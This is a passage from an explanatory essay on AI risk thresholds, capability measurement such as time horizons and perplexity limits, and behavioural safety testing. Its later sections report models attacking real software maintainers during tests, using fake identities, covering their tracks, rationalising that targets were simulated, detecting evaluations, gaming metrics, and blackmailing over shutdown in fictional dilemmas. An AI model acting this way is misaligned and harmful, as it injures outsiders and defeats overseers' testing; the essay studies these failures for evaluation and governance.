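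In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. A rule to "halt until we have specified the standard" constrains a company only as much as the standard it then writes for itself.

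At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company acknowledged that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The first version, in 2023, tied those measures to levels of ability, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* anticipates that some people will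 be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July centres on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports with provision for external review, and separately lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The new policy replaces a promise about the level of risk with a duty to describe and defend that level, which is more honest if nobody can keep the promise, and also easier to satisfy.

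According to Koessler and colleagues, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as first published in 2024, likewise set capability thresholds and used models of how harm could come about. They found something closer to a risk threshold in Google's AI principles of 2018. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They call this threshold very vague, and it leaves Google to weigh the benefits against the risks.

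### Safe enough in itself, or no worse than the others

All the limits above are absolute, meaning they cap the danger from a system regardless of what anyone else does. A relative standard compares the system with its rivals, or with what the world would be like without it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

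The case for such clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company's model, a second company that withholds the same ability protects hardly anyone, and its honest customers lose a useful product. The more careful company may also fall behind the less careful one. And an absolute limit on each system would forbid a system that carries some risk but might reduce the total, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

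But the argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one capable model, so a second adds little risk, whereas each additional system that might escape human control adds another chance of an escape. If ten companies each run a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its system is no worse than its rivals', but together they impose a risk of about 1 per cent a year. The most capable model in the world may also have no comparable rival.

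Relative standards can also drift. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents it from becoming the worst, but companies that adopt the same clause still only have to be more protective than the worst company. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, so that help doesn't look smaller as newer models become common.

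For loss of control, then, an absolute limit on the combined risk from all developers makes more sense than a comparison between them. No company can enforce such a limit alone, but a government could set the total and divide it among developers, much as the limits for a chemical site cover all its hazards together. Until a government does this, a company that keeps to a strict limit may lower the total risk only slightly, which is the strongest practical reason for the clauses about rivals. Whether the benefits of moving faster could justify a higher limit is a separate calculation.

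### If nobody can estimate the probability

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the risk. The figures quoted above range from 10 to 90 per cent, and they don't all describe the same event. Russell told PC Gamer that he couldn't say where other people's widely quoted estimates come from. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and no feasible number of tests could directly confirm that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million. A critic can fairly question the use of a limit if nobody can tell whether a system meets it.

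British regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. *Risk quantification used in decision making* quotes the view that tolerability "depends upon our ability to quantify and compare risks", yet concludes that the estimate should inform a decision but not determine it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions to all risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". On that reading, an inspector can find a risk unacceptable without a precise figure.

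A limit can be useful even when the estimates are poor, because it requires the developer to prove that the system is safe enough. Without one, a developer can answer every warning by pointing out that critics haven't shown the system to be dangerous. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, the developer has to show that the risk is lower than that, and "we don't know" counts as a failure. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. Disagreement over the estimates also matters little when they are this far above the limit. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 25 per cent both think the system fails.

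If no developer could currently show that a superhuman system meets the limit, this reply amounts to a ban until one can. Russell would probably accept that, as he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. People who would not accept a ban should say what higher risk they would impose, and on whom. A strict limit that everyone expects companies to meet with invented figures would be worse than either a ban or an openly stated higher limit.

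Limits on warning events may be more practical for now. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of an event that could lead to harm is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harm itself, though it is harder to say how often such an event is acceptable. For example, a regulator could require developers to show that an agent will break out of its test environment less than once in, say, 1,000 years of operation, and could count any breakouts. OpenAI would already have to explain the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic would also have to explain itself, since Axios reports that it found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing.

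## Measuring how far a system exceeds human ability

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Applying such a limit requires measuring the gap. Evaluators have usually done this by giving people and models the same tasks, which works as long as people can do the tasks and evaluators can afford to time them. Both conditions are getting harder to meet, and OpenAI has proposed measuring how accurately a model predicts text, which doesn't require testing people.

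### Timing people on the same tasks

A human baseline is the result people achieve on a test under known conditions, such as their average score or the time they need. It's of little use once the best models score close to the maximum, because the test can no longer distinguish a model that is slightly better than people from one that is far better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

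METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, postpones saturation because evaluators can always add longer tasks. METR measures how long people take on each task and runs the model on it about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

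METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model's odds of success double each time the task length halves. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, about the level of the best models in early 2026, its odds are even on a 12-hour task, 2 to 1 on a 6-hour task, and 4 to 1 on a 3-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours.

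In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, probably because it covers a different period. Over ten months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 32 hours of human work at the slower rate and 68 hours at the faster one.

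### Why the measure weakens as tasks get longer

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. To time five engineers on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for five months of skilled work, and some of the engineers would probably fail. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

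These gaps affect individual horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, each horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people never finish.

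Each doubling of a time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

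METR updated its measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a time horizon based mostly on such tasks probably overstates what a model can do on others.

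The difference may be very large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff may well give agents vaguer tasks than benchmarks do, so the two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing. An overestimate is the less dangerous error for a safety threshold, but a company can hardly plan its safeguards around a number that might be wrong by a factor of 30.

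A time horizon also cannot measure how far a system exceeds people when it does something no person can, because the task has no human completion time. For example, no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis before a system did. Even on ordinary tasks, the horizon measures the length of the jobs a model can finish, not how much better than a person it does them.

### Combining many tests into one scale

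Another way round saturation is to link old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from the scores of models that have taken more than one. One version of GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on a mock school mathematics contest but only 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Many such comparisons show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, so Epoch AI can place a new model that takes only FrontierMath on the same scale as an old one that took only the school contest.

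The Epoch Capabilities Index has arbitrary units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. A score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15 per cent more capable than one with 130, and it doesn't show how the model compares with a person. People can be placed on the scale only if they take the same tests. The index also still needs some benchmark that the best models haven't saturated.

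Anthropic uses its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public scores, because few results link the internal tests to the external ones. Outsiders can't rerun the internal tests, so they must largely trust Anthropic's scores.

### Scoring a model on the next piece of text

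Pretraining loss needs neither human baselines nor test questions. Evaluators take a text that the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is another way to write the same number:

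$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss and perplexity. If, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05, the negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. The loss is their average, about 2.0, and the perplexity is about 7.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a loss of 1.54 and a perplexity of 4.6.

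Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this simple score tracks the main source of AI progress. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. In Pachocki's view, most AI methods only use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. The idea is plausible because a model that has to predict the next line of a proof will do better if it can follow the proof. But the score doesn't measure what else the model can do, and it has no natural human reference point. People don't write programs by guessing one token at a time, so a person's perplexity would be a poor measure of their ability.

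### OpenAI's curve and the limits it proposes

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked the score privately since at least 2019. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the scores of 13 models, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37 per cent, and could compress a 1,000-token file into about 1,430 bits. At 0.76, the probability is 47 per cent and the file takes about 1,100 bits.

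Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss curve. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months at the recent rate, or roughly three years at the older one.

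Some of the steepness may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the amount of test code is small. Newer models also train more heavily on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them more capable in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* seems to weaken the concern about code training, because it found that scores on code, web text and other material moved closely together in models whose weights anyone can download.

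Pachocki proposes turning the score into "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The next limit would have its own milestone. By the time anyone first uses such models, developers would also have agreed on how to evaluate them and how to challenge one another's arguments that the models are safe.

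Eight days later, Altman and Brockman adopted the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (quoted by Constantin). Their limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. But they named no first limit, checker or penalty. A first limit of 0.60 would permit every model that Pachocki discusses, while one of 0.76 would restrict OpenAI now or very soon. Without a checker or a penalty, each company would score itself on private code and risk little except its reputation if it crossed the limit. Altman and Brockman also want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity only compares one model with another. Somebody would still have to work out which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over people.

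That may be difficult. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes the general point. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four difficulties that he names himself:

- Companies' scores are hard to compare.
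- The scores are remote from tests that would tell a developer what to do.
- They leave out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, so the floor is above zero, and a developer can't tell how much room remains.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve in return. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their values. Kaplan's main objections are to using loss as a limit.

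One is that loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures Kaplan gives, which use Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |
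| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A regulator who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 as the most advanced of the four OpenAI models and missed most of the progress that came from training models to reason. OpenAI's published curve misses even more progress. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

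The index may exaggerate this difference somewhat. Benchmarks tend to consist of problems with checkable answers, which are also the problems reinforcement learning handles best, so an index built from them would favour o1 and o3. But OpenAI's customers could see the improvement too, and a limit that didn't account for it would be badly incomplete.

Laws based on computing power have had a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This rule rests largely on the assumption that progress comes from bigger pretraining runs. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which the 2026 curve contradicts, but the warning about gains from other methods has held up well. Perplexity is better than a count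 of operations in at least one respect, because it improves when a company discovers how to train a better model with the same computing power.

Kaplan also objects that companies could change the number by how they set up training or format the test. Davidmanheim points out that the number can also shift without bad intent, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and each smaller piece is easier to predict. If two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same text, but one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Evaluators can correct for this by using a common unit of text, as Ivanov did.

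Deliberate gaming is harder to correct. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, so the model would pass any limit on how low the loss may go. An auditor would catch this at once. Subtler cases might be unclear, for example if a company switched to predicting several tokens at a time, or trained on data that raised the measured loss in a way that was hard to undo. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

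The objection most relevant to safety is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan as writing that this "may be a more dangerous path." Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that fools the scorer, and Pachocki's September warning about models that only express good values applies here too. A developer might then stay under the limit with a model as capable as the forbidden one but less trustworthy. Whether this would happen depends on how much capability further reinforcement learning can add to an existing base model, which nobody has shown for the best models.

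Kaplan proposes tracking several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others, and keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' work. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they make a limit harder to define. A model's overall capability could be below the limit while its ability to evade monitoring is above it, so the companies must agree beforehand which measure decides.

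### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a fixed limit. He fitted an equation to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. On these figures, the limit could slow progress to no less than about 52 per cent of its previous rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

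The real effect might be smaller. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. A company that could no longer improve pretraining would also presumably put more people and computers into everything else. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry that if researchers keep discovering better pretraining methods during a pause, a company that later breaks or leaves the agreement could apply them all at once.

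Even so, they favour the proposal because an incomplete limit still gains time, companies could amend it after the first obvious attempts at gaming, and a third party could prepare a shared test set. They consider it important that such a third party judge compliance. Favouring the proposal also seems the more reasonable conclusion from Kaplan's evidence. The Sonnet figures show that a limit on loss would miss a great deal, which is a reason to add other limits rather than abandon it. Kaplan's warning about riskier training would be a stronger objection if companies capped loss but left reinforcement learning entirely unrestricted.

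### What a capability score can trigger

Anthropic's July 2026 policy already includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's investigation of the company as evidence that it had already met it.

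Whether a system counts as exceeding human ability can depend on the measure chosen. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models has been falling seven times faster since February, but capability indices show no similar acceleration. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction of a single token need not improve finished work by as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a company that chooses its own measure can also influence whether it is judged to have crossed its own threshold.

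Developers can still use a capability score to tell when they have to show that a system is safe. But the score can't prove that it is, because two models with the same loss and the same index might behave very differently when nobody is watching. A low score is some evidence of safety if the model is too weak to do the harm in question, but developers can't use that argument for a superhuman system. This is why Pachocki ties each limit to progress in monitoring. He expects new abilities to appear in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to work less well and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

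## Testing behaviour, and what a passed test shows

The most direct way to find out whether a capable system is safe is to give it chances to do harm and record what it does. Capability tests such as METR's measure what a model can do, while a behavioural test has to establish what it will do when it has the opportunity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". A model that fails such a test is unsafe in at least one way, but it is less clear what a pass shows.

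### From a feared harm to a failure rate

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind that AISI built that year. The evaluators first chose a harm, the supply-chain attack, in which someone hides malicious code in software that other people then install. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried this on real people during an earlier AISI test, which is why they chose it.

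An automated pipeline then wrote 100 scenarios, each giving the model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. A model could do badly at the challenge and still pass the test, but it failed if it attacked someone outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains free software.

AISI used another model, Claude Opus 5, to simulate the outside world so that the scenarios could be run safely. When the tested model ran a command or opened a web page, Opus 5 generated a realistic response, and nothing reached the internet. AISI repeated each scenario two to five times per model.

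Opus 5 also classified the results on a five-stage scale, from investigating an outsider's software to trying to deliver malicious code. Opus 5 was one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own runs. This probably had little effect on the results here, because an attempted delivery is easy to recognise. Self-grading would matter more for a harm like subtly sabotaged research, which an examiner may be unable to judge without help.

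| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
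| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Finally, the evaluators have to infer from these rates how the models would behave in real use, and the same score can support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed an attack and then gave up, mostly because something was in the way, so a slightly more resourceful version might well fail the test. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the run was due to end. All 100 scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates are weak evidence of how any of these models would behave while managing a hospital's records.

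### Clean trials and rare failures

Even if the scenarios matched real use perfectly, a clean record would leave room for rare failures. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An examiner who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The answer comes from setting the chance equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms:

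$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is very close when *p* is small. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. It may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in a billion, an examiner needs 3 billion trials without a failure. Showing that a system meets Russell's looser limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million a year, would take 300 million years without an extinction.

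The upper bound is 1 per cent for Opus 5.5, from 300 clean runs, and 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 500. Both bounds are too low, because the rule assumes independent trials and AISI ran the same 100 scenarios several times. Repeating a scenario provides less information than running a new one. If the repeats added no information, the bound for both models would be 3 per cent.

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could confirm the failure rates people wanted from aircraft software. One computer would have to run without failing for about 340,000 years to support a claim that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion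 the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By their rule of thumb, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000, if examiners know nothing else about it.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could get through 3 billion one-minute trials in about two days. But the same number of day-long trials would take them about eight years, and developers would need billions of realistic situations that really differ from one another.

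Developers can also search the records they already have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests, after a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A failure rate should be based on the number of real opportunities to break into an outside system, which is much smaller than 481 million and harder to count. The first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and a model without access to an outside system can't break into one. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate below 1 in 100 million, which is therefore too low.

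In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test sample. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability in the sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows, so they can extend the trend to larger numbers of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests would cause a failure once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 requests once in 100,000. On that trend, the worst of 10,000 would cause a failure roughly once in 10,000 tries, and the developer would know this before seeing any failures. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled.

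This method improves on counting, but it depends on future requests resembling the sampled ones. It would not catch a model that behaves perfectly until a particular cue appears, because the sample would contain no trend to extrapolate. One such cue is a sign that the model is in real use rather than a test.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of it. Nine frontier models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at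 work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and material. Its 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. It also found two flaws in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit one model, which understated the ability of some others by up to 0.08. About 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts, which should have made no difference. The two papers' scores are therefore not directly comparable, although the trend within each family is clear enough.

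Both studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked about a finished transcript. A model that can do this may not check whether it is in a test while it works, and checking may not change its behaviour. Still, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output referred too often to being in a test.

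More trials don't help if a model detects that every scenario is a test. Even 3 billion runs without a failure would only put an upper limit on how often it fails when it detects a test.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it normally did at the time, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

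In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. The behaviour continued from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

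The test was partly to blame. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear to have no permitted solution. AISI hadn't told the agent to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought that alignment-trained models needed that instruction. But Mythos 5 also took such actions in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the attack was a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether it would. They took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was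 real. They then let the model continue in a simulator, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked it whether continuing the attack would harm anyone.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Its behaviour didn't change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 statements in place. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack prevented the attack in all but 3 of 25 runs.

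The investigators suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such a file. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The investigators catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think training may have favoured such reasoning because it gets tasks done, but they call their evidence indirect.

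Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack and still carry it out, so its answers in an interview were poor evidence of how it would act on a long task. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although for some of them it nearly disappeared when the investigators reworded the question. An examiner also can't excuse bad behaviour because the model said it was in a simulation, since models sometimes say this when it is false and they have good evidence against it.

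The replay also makes the clean scores in AISI's larger test harder to interpret. In that test, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs. Later Anthropic models behaved much better, but they also suspected such a test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop in failure rate, from 60 per cent to zero for Opus 5.5, comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 32 per cent may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning invented results.

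Examiners can compare the runs in which a model says it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. This comparison is limited because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. According to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they are unaware of being tested.

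### Training on the test

A developer can also spoil a test by training on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic with a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

The obvious remedy was to write thousands of similar dilemmas and train a model on examples of an AI behaving well in them. With about 10,000 examples, misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also showed the AI thinking through its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with roughly three times as much of this material. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range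 of situations and played no part in the training. The test results alone would not have revealed this.

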